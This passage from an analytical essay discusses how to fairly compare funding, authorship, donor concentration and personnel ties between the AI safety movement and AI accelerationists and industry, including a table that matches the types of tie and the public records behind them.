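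In 2020, 38 percent of papers had a company author but only about 11 percent acknowledged company funding, because an employee's salary and a company's grant to a university are different ties. An analyst who searched only the acknowledgements would miss most of the company staff. Neither author affiliations nor acknowledgements reliably show free computing power, which can be worth more to a university lab than cash.

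Gnewuch and colleagues also found that industry-funded papers tended to cite other industry-funded papers. Critics of AI safety make a similar complaint about that field. Both patterns may have the same innocent explanation, which is that people cite work on their own subject and companies fund some subjects much more than others. Industry-funded papers were also about three times as likely as papers with other funding to be highly cited. That could be because industry-funded researchers had better resources, or because companies were good at picking researchers who were already successful.

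None of these figures measures support for faster AI development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produced the most papers in the Columbia students' AI safety canon, so "industry research" includes much of the work that accelerationists object to. A study of company influence would need to compare the conclusions of company-funded and independent researchers on the same question, as Lundh and colleagues did in medicine.

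### Accelerationists without an organisation

Some accelerationists would reject this comparison because they see the safety side as a large set of professionally staffed nonprofits and their own side as mostly unpaid individuals who post online. Effective accelerationism did start in 2022 among people writing online under pseudonyms, and it has no equivalent of Coefficient Giving to fund fellowships, conferences and research groups. Johnston also found that some of the most active critics of AI safety had no known ties to the industry.

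Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists one of the accelerationist movement's founders, under his pseudonym Beff Jezos, among its "patron saints." This shows a shared outlook and some admiration, but it doesn't show that Andreessen paid him. Treating every accelerationist as an industry agent would repeat the mistake of critics who treat every researcher worried about AI as an agent of Moskovitz.

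However, acceleration can have paid advocates without nonprofits, because companies that profit from fast development have their own reasons to pay people to argue against regulation. Accelerationists therefore have less need of philanthropists. Safety also has many unpaid supporters, such as the volunteers in Stop AI. A map of organisations omits both the company-paid advocates and the unpaid supporters.

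Leaving out unpaid supporters can make a side look much more tightly coordinated than it would if they counted as nodes. Think Big, American Mission and Building the Future, a newer committee that favours data centres, all belong to Leading the Future's network. If groups that share a funder are linked, these three have all three possible ties and a density of 1. Adding 97 unpaid posters with no recorded ties would lower the density to 3 out of 4,950, or 0.0006.

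### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Several people and companies don't fit on either side. Transformer's *Public First* lists a $250,000 donor from Google DeepMind and a $5,000 donor from OpenAI, along with six from Anthropic. OpenAI's president funded the opposing network. According to Curi, he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff revolted. A map that assigned donors to sides by employer would put the $5,000 donor on the wrong side. Google is a large shareholder in Anthropic, competes with it, and belongs to trade groups that oppose many AI rules.

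An analyst comparing the two sides would first have to choose the same kind of activity for both. Weiss-Blatt's total of almost $3 billion includes more than ten years of technical research and training, so comparing it with two years of Leading the Future's election spending would be meaningless. If the safety total includes research, the industry total should include the companies' research too, and the analyst would have to decide which total should include Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety teams. Comparing election spending with election spending, or lobbying with lobbying, avoids most of this problem.

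The types of tie should also match, along with the records behind them:

| Tie | Safety example | Industry example | Record available for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election money | Anthropic staff to Public First | The Brockmans to Leading the Future | FEC filings |
| Advocacy with secret donors | Public First Action | Build American AI | Tax returns, without donors' names |
| Board seat | Luke Muehlhauser at Anthropic until 2024 | Marc Andreessen at Meta | Company announcements and filings |
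| Staff in government | Horizon fellows | Former Andreessen Horowitz partners | Employment histories; financial disclosures for senior officials |
| Authorship | Nonprofit researchers | Company researchers | Affiliations on papers |

For groups with secret donors, the analyst could publish a range for the Herfindahl index. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's disclosed gifts made up a quarter of what Public First Action said it had raised. The group's index would be about 0.06 if thousands of small donors gave the rest, and 0.63 if one other person did. The range for Build American AI is wider because it has no such breakdown. Guessing at the missing donors for one group but not the other would bias the comparison.

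Past jobs need the same cut-off date on both sides. A five-year limit would link Krishnan to Andreessen Horowitz and Holden Karnofsky to Coefficient Giving, but might leave out Dario Amodei's work advising Open Philanthropy in 2017. With no limit, Amodei's work would count, but so would that of every official who once worked for Google, Meta or Microsoft, and there are far more of them.
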